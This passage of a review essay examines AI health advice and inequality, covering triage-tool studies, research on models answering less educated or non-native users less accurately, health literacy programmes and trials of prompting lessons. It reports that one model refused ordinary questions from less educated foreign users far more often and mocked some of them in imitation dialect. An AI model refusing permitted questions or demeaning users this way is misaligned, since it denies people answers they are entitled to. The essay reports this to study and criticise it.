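Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Over three days in January 2026, the researchers entered 16 versions of each case, each in a new conversation. The versions combined four factors: the patient's race, gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble accessing care. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

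Half of the cases were borderline, where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable. In these cases, the tool's recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) when nobody had played the symptoms down, and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) when somebody had, which is four times as often. The twelvefold increase reported in the press is a misreading of an odds ratio of 11.7. The counts themselves give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The researchers' figure is higher because their statistical model compares versions of the same case, and probably also because the shifts clustered in a few cases. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

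In borderline cases, a shift towards less urgent care was seldom a mistake. Only 3 of the 480 responses recommended less urgent care than the doctors would accept. In cases that clearly called for a doctor within two days or for emergency care, the tool underestimated the urgency in 13.4% of responses when friends or family had played the symptoms down and in 17.9% when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A relative's opinion can evidently change a close decision, such as the choice between the emergency department and a doctor's appointment the next day, but there is no sign that it made the tool miss clear emergencies more often.

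In most of these experiments, users could avoid the problem by asking neutrally, checking their spelling or leaving out what a friend thinks, but they would first have to know that these things affect the answer. A friend's opinion is also natural to mention, since a human doctor would have no trouble setting it aside.

### Same question, different person

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) kept the questions fixed and changed only who seemed to be asking them. The study used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. A short biography before each question described a user with more or less education, native or non-native English and, in some versions, a particular country of origin. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answered with each biography and with none, so any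 consistent difference in accuracy had to come from the biography.

On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native speakers. The gaps were smaller on the science questions, where Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, Llama 3's result was weak and applied only to less educated users who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small drop could have been chance. Overall, accuracy fell most when the biography combined little education with non-native English.

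Country mattered less for highly educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for those from the United States, Iran and China, while Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions. When the biographies described less educated people from the same countries, all three models were less accurate on the science questions, and Claude was also less accurate on the misconception questions.

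Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Some of its replies to less educated users were openly mocking and written in imitation dialect. It refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including anatomy and women's health, though it answered such questions correctly for other people.

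Teaching users to write better prompts would not have fixed this, because the questions were already clear and complete. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the cause is partly training, in which developers use people's ratings to teach a model which answers are better. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model might then learn to give people who seem uninformed the answer they expect, or to refuse to answer to avoid misleading them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

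The biographies are the weakest part of the design. A language model wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies rely on stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the results. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but an assistant with a memory feature can carry personal details from one conversation into the next, so a user may have supplied a biography without meaning to.

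People could protect themselves by revealing as little as possible about who they are, but that conflicts with the instruction to give the assistant more context, and it would often make the answer worse. A patient's age, sex and medical history can all change the right advice, just as Marta's rights depended on where she lived.

These three models are now outdated, but the ChatGPT Health study is a partial retest on a product from January 2026. In the borderline cases, the advice shifted in 7.1% of responses when the prompt described the patient as Black and in 9.6% when it did not mention race. It shifted in 9.2% of responses for women and 7.5% for men. Neither difference was statistically significant.

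In cases that clearly needed prompt care, the tool underestimated the urgency in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for the others, which is again not a significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are consistent with anything from half the odds of an underestimate to more than seven times the odds. According to NDTV, the researchers warned that they could not rule out clinically meaningful differences. They also did not vary education or English, the two traits with the broadest effects in 2024.

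Yun and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2025 that did find differences. Gourabathina and colleagues changed the tone, sentence structure and demographic details of patients' messages, and treatment recommendations shifted by 7% to 9% on average. Kearney and colleagues found that indirect clues to a person's race could systematically influence medical advice. The average from Gourabathina and colleagues combines the effects of identity and wording, so it can't show how much of the shift depended on who seemed to be asking. Any such figure should also be compared with how often the advice changes when the same message is sent twice, since Yun and colleagues found so much disagreement from repetition alone.

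### What is known about current systems

Researchers tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT Health and a range of open-weight models in 2026 and found that they still gave somewhat different, and sometimes worse, answers to people who wrote less fluently or asked a slanted question. These effects were mostly modest where researchers measured their size. Adding test results to a description of symptoms changed the advice much more, at least in the milder cases.

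There is much less evidence that current assistants give people worse answers for seeming uneducated or foreign. The evidence comes mainly from three models from 2024, and the effect may be smaller or larger now. Developers may have trained away the refusals and mockery, which are easy to spot once somebody looks for them. But a small loss of accuracy is harder to see, and many assistants now have memory features that give them more personal details, which could affect their answers. The experiment is easy to repeat because it needs only multiple-choice questions, some biographies and access to the models.

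It is also unclear how much these differences affect what people go on to do. The studies of wording and identity graded the answers but did not track what people decided. A person with limited English might get a slightly worse answer and also have more trouble understanding it, which would make the gap in outcomes wider than the gap in answers. Or they might ask a relative to read the reply with them and do better than someone who was sure they had understood.

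Responsibility for unequal treatment should depend partly on who can detect it. Users see only their own answers, so they cannot tell whether someone else got a better one to the same question, but a developer can compare such answers before releasing the model.

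## What did health literacy programmes show about who benefits?

A lesson in prompting could help people who leave out symptoms or ask slanted questions. But the people who sign up for it, understand it and remember it might be the ones who already get good answers. Health services have run into this problem for decades while teaching patients to read labels, question doctors and manage chronic illnesses. Researchers have sometimes checked whether poorer and less educated people gained as much as everyone else.

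### From patients' skills to services' demands

*Health literacy* is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Researchers have often measured it with reading tests, treating it as something a patient has or lacks. *Increasing Health Literacy May Reduce Health Inequalities* (Gibney, Bruton and colleagues, 2020) reports that a survey of eight European countries put 47.6% of people in the "inadequate" or "problematic" range. The information itself is probably part of the reason so many people have trouble with it.

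Since the early 2000s, researchers have therefore also studied the demands that health services make on people, according to *Which criteria characterize a health literate health care organization?*. A patient who misunderstands instructions full of jargon may understand the same instructions in plain words without having learned anything in between. In 2021, the World Health Organization defined health literacy as personal knowledge and competencies, but added that organisations and resources affect what people can do with them. On this view, according to *Insights into organizational health literacy in Italian hospitals*, health literacy is "not the sole responsibility of the individuals", and everyone who provides information shares that responsibility.

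People's own skills still matter. In *The value of health literacy for Global Health and One Health*, Okan and Winkler (2026) reject the idea that low health literacy is an individual deficiency, but they want schools to teach health literacy and concede that structural change won't be enough on its own.

The best-known way to put this into practice is called *universal precautions*. The name comes from infection control, where staff wear gloves whenever they handle blood because they can't tell who carries a virus. In health communication, it means assuming that any patient may have trouble understanding, and communicating simply with everyone. *Health Literacy 2.0* dates the approach to 2010 and describes a toolkit that helps American clinics adopt it. A clinic first assesses its own practices. Staff then improve signs and written materials, help patients manage their medicines and use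 "teach-back", in which patients restate the instructions in their own words so that the doctor can check whether the original explanation worked.

Patients who struggle are hard to identify, so helping only them is less efficient than it might seem. Patients may go to great lengths to hide their confusion, and professionals are poor at detecting it, according to *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine*. Doctors also tend to overrate their ability to detect it. In *Health Literacy Perceptions and Knowledge in Pediatric Continuity Practices*, most thought they could judge health literacy adequately. Formal tests don't solve the problem either, because a person's health literacy changes with the topic and over time, as *How doctors make themselves understood in primary care consultations* notes. For example, an engineer who reads contracts for a living may take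 in very little in the hour after a cancer diagnosis.

Simplifying things for everyone may still leave some people without enough help. Two papers propose keeping the simple default and adding to it. *Health Literacy 2.0* argues for a screening test, and *Universal Precautions Plus* cites a randomised trial in an emergency department in which patients learned even more when they also received further materials.

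### Leaflets and flour

The *agentic demand* of a public health measure is how much people have to notice, understand, decide and do for themselves before they benefit. Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* that agentic demand is a fundamental influence on how well a measure works, and for whom.

Their main example is folic acid, a vitamin that lowers the risk of some serious birth defects if women take it around the time of conception. A health service can recommend it in a leaflet, but the leaflet works only if a woman sees, reads and understands it, then buys the tablets and takes them. If millers instead add folic acid to all commercial wheat flour, a woman benefits as long as she keeps eating ordinary bread.

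Some people drop out at every step, so a measure with more steps reaches fewer people. Adams and colleagues add that the steps require understanding, time, money and mental energy, which better-off people tend to have more of. Small differences between groups at each step can therefore multiply into a large difference at the end. They cite research in which information campaigns about folic acid worsened social inequalities in women's folate levels more than adding folic acid to food did.

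Surveys confirm that most women don't follow advice about folic acid. *Social Inequalities in Prenatal Folic Acid Supplementation* found that only 26% of pregnant women in France took it around conception, and that those with less education or income were less likely to. In an Italian survey, *Folic Acid Supplementation Adherence During Pregnancy*, 22.6% followed the guidelines. Neither figure shows whether the other women never received the advice or received it but didn't follow it.

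A hypothetical example shows how much extra steps can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a measure has five steps, and 90% of a better-off group and 70% of a worse-off group succeed at each. If people must complete all five to benefit, 59% of the first group (0.9⁵) and 17% of the second (0.7⁵) will do so. With a single step, 90% and 70% would benefit.

| Steps | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
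|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 81% | 49% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 73% | 34% | 39 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 42 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 32 | 12.3 |

These numbers are pessimistic but not absurd. In the invented case, the worse-off group's share is 72% lower than the other group's. *Does Consideration and Assessment of Effects on Health Equity Affect the Conclusions* describes a "staircase" of successive losses that can make a treatment or programme up to two thirds less effective in vulnerable groups.

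The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but a woman who has read and understood the leaflet is probably more likely than average to buy the tablets. At the extreme, the same 70% of the worse-off group would succeed at every step, and 70% would benefit. The true figure for that group should therefore lie between 17% and 70%.

The arithmetic can support teaching, though it is often taken as an argument against it. If a course raised the worse-off group's success at every step from 70% to 80%, the share that benefits would almost double, from 17% to 33%. Removing two of the five steps, with no teaching, would have nearly the same effect (34%). Which is better depends on whether it is easier to improve people's performance at every step or to remove steps, and on who attends the course.

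### How often do demanding measures widen gaps?

Researchers use the term *intervention-generated inequality* when a well-meant measure widens the gap between groups by helping better-off people more. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* summarises a model by Veinot and colleagues of how this can happen: disadvantaged people may be less likely to have access to the measure, take it up, stick with it or benefit when they do.

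The broadest recent evidence comes from *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026), an umbrella review of 35 reviews. Hayre and colleagues sorted measures into five tiers by agentic demand, from welfare payments and laws (lowest) to education and behaviour programmes (highest). They report that intervention-generated inequality occurred only among measures with high demand.

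Hayre and colleagues name only three reviews that found disadvantaged people faring worse. In a review of peer networks in schools, poorer pupils had worse behavioural outcomes. In a review of courses for managing a long-term illness, the clinical benefits went mainly to people with higher literacy unless the course was tailored to disadvantaged patients. In a review of food labels, one trial found that low-income men chose less nutritious products than higher-income men. The three reviews include 58 primary studies, not all of which compared richer and poorer people. The two most demanding tiers of measures contain 14 reviews, and Hayre and colleagues acknowledge that most reviews of demanding measures did not find the problem.

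The claim that it occurred *only* there is even less certain. Public smoking bans count as a low-demand measure, and children's exposure to smoke at home fell by 28% after such bans. But only one of the underlying studies compared social groups, and it found that the bans protected only children in households with higher-skilled occupations. Job programmes for unemployed people, which Hayre and colleagues put in the least demanding tier with cash benefits, reduced depression mainly among the better educated. Many reviews of low-demand measures did not compare groups, or covered programmes open only to poor people. Studies of a cash benefit for poor families could not find this kind of inequality, because rich families don't receive the benefit.

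The umbrella review by Hayre and colleagues misreports one piece of contrary evidence. It says that digital exercise programmes worked better for people of low socioeconomic status, but the original study, *The effectiveness of digital interventions for increasing physical activity* (Western, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite. It combined 19 randomised trials of websites, apps, text messages and wearable devices. The programmes raised physical activity by 0.34 standard deviations among people of high status, a modest but clear effect, and by 0.06 among people of low status, which could easily be zero. Adding more techniques for changing behaviour, such as goal setting and feedback, made no difference to either group.

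Two reviews of healthy eating programmes give a better idea of how often teaching widens gaps between social groups. *Are interventions to promote healthy eating equally effective for all?* (McGill, Anwar and colleagues, 2015) found 18 interventions that educated or counselled individuals. Eight probably widened the gap, including all four programmes of dietary counselling, while five narrowed it and five had no clear effect either way. The pattern weakened when the review counted only results with a reported significance test, of which five widened the gap and three narrowed it. Taxes and subsidies looked better, with ten of 18 narrowing the gap and two widening it, but 17 of those 18 results were modelled rather than measured after an actual price change.

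*Suggested explanations for the (in)effectiveness of nutrition information interventions among adults* (Van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues, 2022) covers 27 studies of information about food, such as labels, guidelines and tailored advice. Twenty of the studies allowed a comparison between groups. In one, the gap between groups narrowed on every measure. In five it widened, in seven the effects were similar, and in seven the results were mixed. Simpler labels, such as traffic-light colours, worked better for both people of low status and everyone else, so the gap stayed the same.

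Demanding measures widen gaps often enough to be a concern, but in well under half of the cases with solid comparisons. Low-demand measures are not automatically fair either. An earlier umbrella review, *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, found that food subsidies and immunisation reduced inequalities, while some other policies had no effect or increased them. *Do multiple community-based interventions on health promotion tackle health inequalities?* also criticises the theory for explaining little about how a given measure produces its effect. High agentic demand is therefore a reason to check who benefits from a measure rather than assume the answer.

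### Where teaching helped disadvantaged people most

Shared decision-making is a good test of whether demanding measures favour the better-off, because it requires patients to learn about their options, work out what they want and discuss it with a doctor. *Do Interventions Designed to Support Shared Decision-Making Reduce Health Inequalities?* (Durand, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 19 studies, with 4,505 participants, of videos, booklets, coaching and other support for shared decision-making. Seven of the studies compared disadvantaged people with better-educated or better-off ones, and in five of these the gap in knowledge, uncertainty or treatment preferences narrowed.

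One study gave people a verbal description of advanced dementia, then showed them a two-minute video of a patient with the illness. Before the video, people with low literacy were more uncertain about what care they would want and more likely to choose aggressive treatment. After it, both differences disappeared. Another study, on prostate cancer screening, presented the same facts in either an entertaining computer program or a standard audio booklet. The format made no significant difference to people with high literacy, but people with low literacy felt less torn about the decision after using the program. This is good evidence that the booklet's format had made the decision harder for them.

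Durand and colleagues conclude that support worked best when it was short, plain and tailored to disadvantaged people. Three of the seven interventions were designed specifically for them. In two studies, low literacy still hindered understanding, even though the material in one of them was meant for people with mixed reading abilities.

The way people received the material probably helped too, although the review did not test this. A woman has to come across a leaflet about folic acid by herself, at the right time in her life. In a study, researchers give people the video or booklet and tell them what it is for, so participants don't have to find it or work out its purpose themselves. Successful teaching of this kind may have a much lower agentic demand than the label "education" suggests.

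*Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* describes a trial that left those first steps to patients. The researchers offered a website with simplified language, pictures, summary tables and short videos to patients in clinics that served many disadvantaged people. Patients offered the website knew no more than those who received usual care. Relatively few had looked at it, and its design could not help those who never opened it. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted the trial.

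Another reason to be cautious about Durand's result is that most of the studies were of low quality, and five of the seven comparisons came from non-randomised studies. Because the review searched for studies of disadvantaged people, it probably found more tailored material than an ordinary clinic would have. Knowledge tests can also make gaps appear to close, since people who start with nearly full marks have little room to improve. The gains were in knowledge and confidence, and the one study that measured blood pressure and whether patients took their medicines found no significant effect on either.

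Later research is broadly consistent with these mixed results. *A mixed methods systematic review of cancer treatment decision-making in vulnerable populations* found that decision aids improved patients' knowledge and made them feel less torn. Simple formats, pictures and help from staff improved results but did not fully remove inequalities in who took part in decisions.

A large Danish trial suggests that teaching people what to do in a particular situation may be easier than raising their general health literacy. *Mapping the extent and nature of research examining health literacy* (McEvoy, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which surveyed 4,150 women, including 670 immigrants from non-Western countries. The programme made women more certain about how to respond to complications in pregnancy. It did not improve their scores for taking an active part in their care or navigating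 the health system.

A more optimistic argument for teaching is that people with the fewest other resources may gain the most from health literacy. In data from 1,005 people in Ireland, Gibney and colleagues found that higher health literacy went with a lower chance of limiting illness only among people of low social status. It went with less smoking and fewer hospital visits among those of low and middle status. But the survey took place at one point in time, so illness may have made health information seem harder to deal with, rather than low health literacy leading to illness. Gibney and colleagues also analysed each status group separately and did not test whether the groups differed. Even if they did, this would show that having health literacy is valuable, but it would not show that a course can teach it.

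### When is a wider gap a bad thing?

Researchers can disagree about whether the same results show a widening gap, because a gap can be measured in two ways. The *absolute* gap is the difference between two groups' rates, and the *relative* gap is one group's rate divided by the other's. In the invented five-step case, the absolute gap was 42 percentage points and the relative gap was 3.5.

Now suppose that a course raises success at each step from 70% to 80% in the worse-off group and from 90% to 95% in the better-off group. The shares that benefit rise to 33% and 77%. The absolute gap grows slightly, to 45 percentage points, while the ratio between the two shares falls to 2.4. However, the worse-off group was twice as likely as the better-off group to miss out before the course and is three times as likely after it, so the relative gap in missing out grows. Anyone who reports that a programme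 "reduced inequality" should say which measure they used.

None of these measures shows whether anybody lost out. In this example, both groups gained about as much (16 and 18 points), and cancelling the course to keep the absolute gap smaller would help nobody. The digital exercise programmes are more troubling because people of low status gained little or nothing from them, although there is no sign that they became less active. The food labels are worse because, according to Hayre and colleagues, some of the more complex ones led low-income men to choose less healthy food than they otherwise would have. That harm is a reason to change those labels, whatever their average effect.

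Wider gaps matter more when people compete. If two tenants use AI systems to write applications for the same flat, the one with the better letter may get it instead of the other. But two people with chest pain both need correct advice, and neither loses anything when the other gets it. A gap can still be a sign of wasted money if the same budget could have reached the people who needed help most. A course could also do indirect harm if a company or health service used it as an excuse not to fix a confusing product.

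### Does the lesson apply to prompting?

Like the leaflet, a lesson in prompting only helps a person who hears about it, takes it, understands it, remembers it when something goes wrong months later, and applies it to a problem they may never have had before. People with more schooling, time and confidence will probably do better at each step. Trials of chatbot training usually start with people who have already agreed to take part, so their results can overstate how many people a public course would reach.

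The reasons for universal precautions also apply to AI assistants. An assistant has less to go on than a doctor, who can see the patient's face, and a fluent message can still lack the decisive fact. In the Chinese legal study, for instance, message length would not have identified the lay students. Knowledge also varies by subject, so a tenant like Marta might be a nurse who describes her symptoms very well but gives a useless account of her lease. It therefore makes sense for assistants to ask everyone for missing facts and use plain words by default, not only with people who seem to need this help.

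Flour fortification is harder to copy in AI systems. Adding folic acid to flour works because almost the same dose suits everyone, and the miller doesn't need to know anything about the person who eats the bread. Good advice depends on facts about the user, which an AI system can ask for but can't supply itself.

Supervised toothbrushing may be a better comparison. In some nursery schools, staff have children brush their teeth every day. The children still do the brushing, but they don't have to remember it or own a toothbrush. *Caries Preventive Interventions and Oral Health Inequalities* lists these programmes and fluoridated water among the measures that potentially reduced inequalities in tooth decay. An assistant that asks "Did the headache come on suddenly?" is similar because the user has to answer but doesn't have to know that the question is important.

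Such questions also have an agentic demand. If an assistant asks three, and 90% of one group and 70% of another can answer each usefully, then 73% and 34% will answer all three usefully. These figures exaggerate the problem, because two good answers are usually better than none, but they are a reason to ask few questions, start with the most important, and prefer ones that people can answer without a blood pressure monitor or a medical record. Other built-in help, such as forms and suggested questions, also depends on users, who can skip or misunderstand it.

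An assistant differs from a leaflet mainly in that it can adapt to each user. Trained staff can also tailor support, but that is expensive. Tailored support seems to have helped disadvantaged people most, both in Durand's review and in the courses on long-term illness. *What works to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in hospitalisations and readmissions?* likewise found that the measures that promoted equity were supportive and fitted to individual needs. An assistant could explain a word, translate a paragraph or check that someone has understood, at any hour and at little extra cost. People who hide their confusion from a doctor might also admit it more readily to a program, although none of these studies tested that.

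Adapting can also go wrong. If doctors are poor at judging who understands, a model with only a few typed sentences to go on may be no better. The 2024 models that gave less accurate answers to less educated users did the opposite of what tailoring is meant to do. It is safer to adapt to what people say they want or have misunderstood than to guesses about who they are. The wording can then vary between people, but everyone should get the same facts and warnings.

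People can also learn to use an assistant through frequent use, which doesn't happen with leaflets. But people learn best from practice when their mistakes are obvious, and a person who receives poor medical advice may never find out. Those who use assistants most will get the most practice, so this kind of learning could widen gaps even without formal training.

Past digital health programmes give little reason to assume that adaptation will be enough. Several of the exercise programmes in Western's review sent people tailored advice or messages, yet the review found no clear benefit for people of low status. However, those programmes were much cruder than a current assistant, and Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors*, note that another review found digital programmes did improve diets among disadvantaged people. They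 examined 41 reviews of digital health programmes and found that most paid little attention to income, education or digital health literacy. If trials of prompting lessons and redesigned assistants also neglect these factors, they could report a good average result for a remedy that does nothing for the people who most need it.

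## Can people be taught to ask well?

Lessons in asking AI chatbots about health already exist. The American Medical Association's handout *AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) gives patients five prompts to copy and fill in, each of which could prevent a different failure.

| What the person asks for | What might otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| Common causes of their symptoms, how these differ, and which details would narrow them down | They leave out a decisive symptom |
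| What someone of their age, gender, lifestyle and goals needs to know | The answer fits a typical patient |
| A term, diagnosis or instruction in simple words | They misunderstand correct information |
| The ways to treat a condition, with the benefits, risks and side effects of each | The answer covers only the treatment they had heard of |
| Questions to put to their doctor | They act on the chat alone |

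The prompt about symptoms is the cleverest of the five. Someone who doesn't know that a sudden headache is more dangerous than a gradual one may not think to say how theirs started. They can still copy a question that gets the model to list the details that matter, though they then have to read the list and reply.

The prompt about personal circumstances is weaker. It doesn't mention medicines, so it might not have led the person with black stools to bring up ibuprofen. The handout also advises against sharing "personal or identifying details", which a cautious reader could take to include their age.

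Qama (2026), in the editorial *Pushing the Boundaries of Health Self-Management With Conversational AI*, describes a broader ability called *prompt literacy*, which means understanding how an AI system interprets prompts, asking effective questions, and refining them based on the answers. For people with chronic conditions, it has a practical side (getting usable information) and an interpretive side (distinguishing the AI's suggestions from professional advice, and judging those suggestions before acting on them). Qama worries that people with this skill will get a detailed plan for managing their illness while others get generic or misleading advice. To narrow that gap, Qama proposes teaching patients and family carers through community programmes and rehabilitation courses.

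### Why practice alone teaches so little

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of people without AI expertise, suggested that they do not learn to prompt well just by trying again when an answer disappoints them. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that novices revise their prompts haphazardly, without a clear idea of what needs to improve.

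Better models did not remove the problem. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) asked 16 people to do tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated timeline, with two assistants based on GPT-4. One was a copy of ordinary ChatGPT. The other could draw on the software's documentation, and after each message it showed prompting advice and a rewritten prompt that the person could use as is.

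Only five of the 16 used the advice. Seven were confident that they already knew how to write prompts, and four pointed out that the assistant accepted whatever they typed. Ten began with a question they might have put to a search engine, such as "how to do correlation in Microsoft excel". Eleven didn't know the software's terms for what they wanted. Two people broke the task into steps, asked about each in turn, and got the instructions they needed.

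The participants were well educated (ten had a master's degree or a doctorate), and software gives much clearer feedback than illness does. When a model invents a menu option, the user can see that it isn't there. Even so, some participants blamed themselves when they couldn't find such options. Experts rated the better assistant's PowerPoint instructions 64% accurate and the other's 38%, but participants' own accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two. People who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't learn which of their prompts worked.

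### A reminder in one sentence

*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) tested a much smaller lesson called a *boost*, a short intervention that strengthens people's own competence. It first measured how much the answers could improve with better prompts.

For this first study, in June and July 2024, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. They chose six things a person should know before having a mammogram or a PSA test (a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer), including the size of the benefit, the harms and the meaning of a positive result, and asked about each in three ways. For the size of the benefit, for example, they asked about the advantage in the least informed prompt, for a probability in the next, and for the absolute effect (how many people out of a given number are better off) in the most informed.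 They sent each of the 36 prompts 20 times to each of GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, the model behind the chatbot Le Chat, and collected 2,160 answers.

Two raters scored each answer on two scales, without knowing which model or type of prompt had produced it. MAPPinfo is an established measure of health information that covers sources, conflicts of interest and graphics as well as benefits and harms. The team's own scale, ebmNucleus, focuses on what people need to make a decision. The two raters often disagreed at first, so a third settled the differences.

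More informed prompts got better answers from all three models. Leaving aside differences between the models, the level of the prompt accounted for 75% of the variation in ebmNucleus scores and 19% of the variation in MAPPinfo scores. The ebmNucleus figure is so high partly because the best prompts included requests for the information that ebmNucleus rewards. The result is still useful because it shows that the models could supply much of this information but often didn't until asked.

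But even with the researchers' best prompts, answers from ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half the maximum, and Le Chat's did somewhat better. A patient who learned to ask exactly as the researchers did would therefore still have received poor information from two of the three systems. The low MAPPinfo scores may be partly due to the scale itself, which was designed for brochures and websites. The researchers also sent only one message per conversation, and follow-up questions might have brought out more information.

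The second study, in October 2024, tested ordinary people's prompts. The researchers recruited 300 adults to roughly match the population of Great Britain by age, sex and ethnicity. Each chose breast or prostate cancer screening as a topic and could send up to four messages to one of the same three models, assigned at random. A random half first saw a reminder called the OARS rule, which told them they needed to know their Options, the Advantages and Risks of each, and "how Steady they are to happen", meaning how likely they are.

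People sent three messages on average, with a median length of seven words. Without the reminder, the answers they received scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus.

These scores make people look slightly worse than they were. The instructions asked them to find out about screening in general, so many answers covered several tests and said less about each one. This affected 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus, but only 8 of the 38 on MAPPinfo. Rebitschek and colleagues reply that people do ask broad questions, which is true, but someone invited for a mammogram might ask a narrower one.

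The reminder improved the answers on both scales, by about 0.45 standard deviations on MAPPinfo and 0.4 on ebmNucleus (converted from the reported statistics). The effect was modest, though large for a single sentence, and did not differ significantly between the three models. The answers still fell well short of the standard for informed decisions.

Prompts became only about one word longer on average (8.2 words against 7.3), but the spread in their length nearly doubled. Some people may have changed their questions a great deal while others ignored the reminder, although a few very long prompts could produce the same pattern.

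OARS helps people phrase a request by listing what a complete answer contains. It does little to help them supply facts about themselves. Someone with a headache who followed the rule would ask about treatments and their risks, but could still forget to mention that the pain came on suddenly. Rebitschek and colleagues also scored only the answers, not what people understood or decided. In the Oxford trial, about half the loss occurred after the model had named a correct condition, and a better question does not prevent that loss.

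### Did the reminder help less educated people as much?

Among people who did not see the reminder, those with more education or more experience with language models got better answers. Each additional standard deviation of education was associated with an ebmNucleus score 0.16 standard deviations higher, and each additional standard deviation of experience with a score 0.26 higher. Age and gender made no significant difference.

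People who used language models more often for health information got answers 0.25 standard deviations worse than others with similar education and general experience, so frequent use had not taught them to ask good health questions. It may have made them comfortable with short questions, or people who ask less carefully may be more inclined to rely on a chatbot.

The difference linked to education is small enough that the reminder could have offset it. Other things being equal, a person one standard deviation below the average in education would score about 0.32 standard deviations lower than a person one above it. The reminder raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, so if it worked equally well for everyone, a less educated person who saw it would do about as well as a more educated person who didn't.

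Rebitschek and colleagues compared the effect of the reminder across models but report no comparison across levels of education, so we don't know whether the reminder worked equally well at every level. About 64% of the 300 participants had a university degree. Only about 17 had left education by the age of 16, and about nine of those saw the reminder. A comparison by education could detect a large difference between graduates and everyone else, but it would show almost nothing about the people with the least schooling.

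### Learning when not to ask

The second large health trial recruited the people the first mostly missed. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two short lessons with Australian adults who had no university education and had used ChatGPT in the past six months. A member of the public proposed the research question, and six others helped design the lessons, which used everyday language.

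In November and December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds, look through seven images with the same messages, or read an official guide to healthy eating. Afterwards, the 592 people included in the analysis rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT each of seven health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Four questions were about general knowledge, such as what gout is, and three asked for personal advice that normally requires a clinician, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

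| Average after viewing | Animation | Images | Healthy eating guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask riskier questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask safer questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lessons made people warier of the riskier questions without putting them off the safer ones. This is better than a general warning, which might have discouraged both. The animation had a larger effect than the images, but it also held people's attention for longer, since they could not leave its page until it finished, while those who saw the images could move on after a minute.

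Ayre and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the lesson, and they acknowledge that intentions often don't become behaviour. They also taught people when to ask but not how to ask. Nobody in the trial wrote a prompt, so the trial can't show whether the lessons led to better answers.

It is also unclear whether avoiding the riskier questions would leave people better off. After the animation, participants were much less inclined to ask ChatGPT whether symptoms meant they should see a doctor (2.39, against 3.13 for the healthy eating group). They were not asked what they would do instead. Calling a nurse would probably be better for them, but waiting at home may be worse. Such advice also dates quickly. The lessons described ChatGPT as it was in late 2023 and early 2024, and their warnings could be too strong or too weak for later versions. The American Medical Association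 already gives different advice, telling patients not to rely on AI for diagnosis but offering them a prompt for exploring what might be causing their symptoms.

For the riskier questions, the researchers found no significant difference in the lessons' effect between people with limited and adequate health literacy. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only 103 participants had limited health literacy, according to a single screening question, and 39 of them saw the animation. By a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, the trial would probably have detected a complete failure of the animation in this group, but would probably have missed an effect half the usual size.

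### Longer lessons

Ma and colleagues taught prompting as the skill of stating *requirements*, the conditions a good result has to meet. They recruited 30 people with little prompting experience and tested them before and after 40 minutes of training. In the tests, participants saw a finished program, such as a game of noughts and crosses or a travel adviser, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. Their score combined the share of requirements they stated correctly with the quality of what GPT-4o produced from the prompt.

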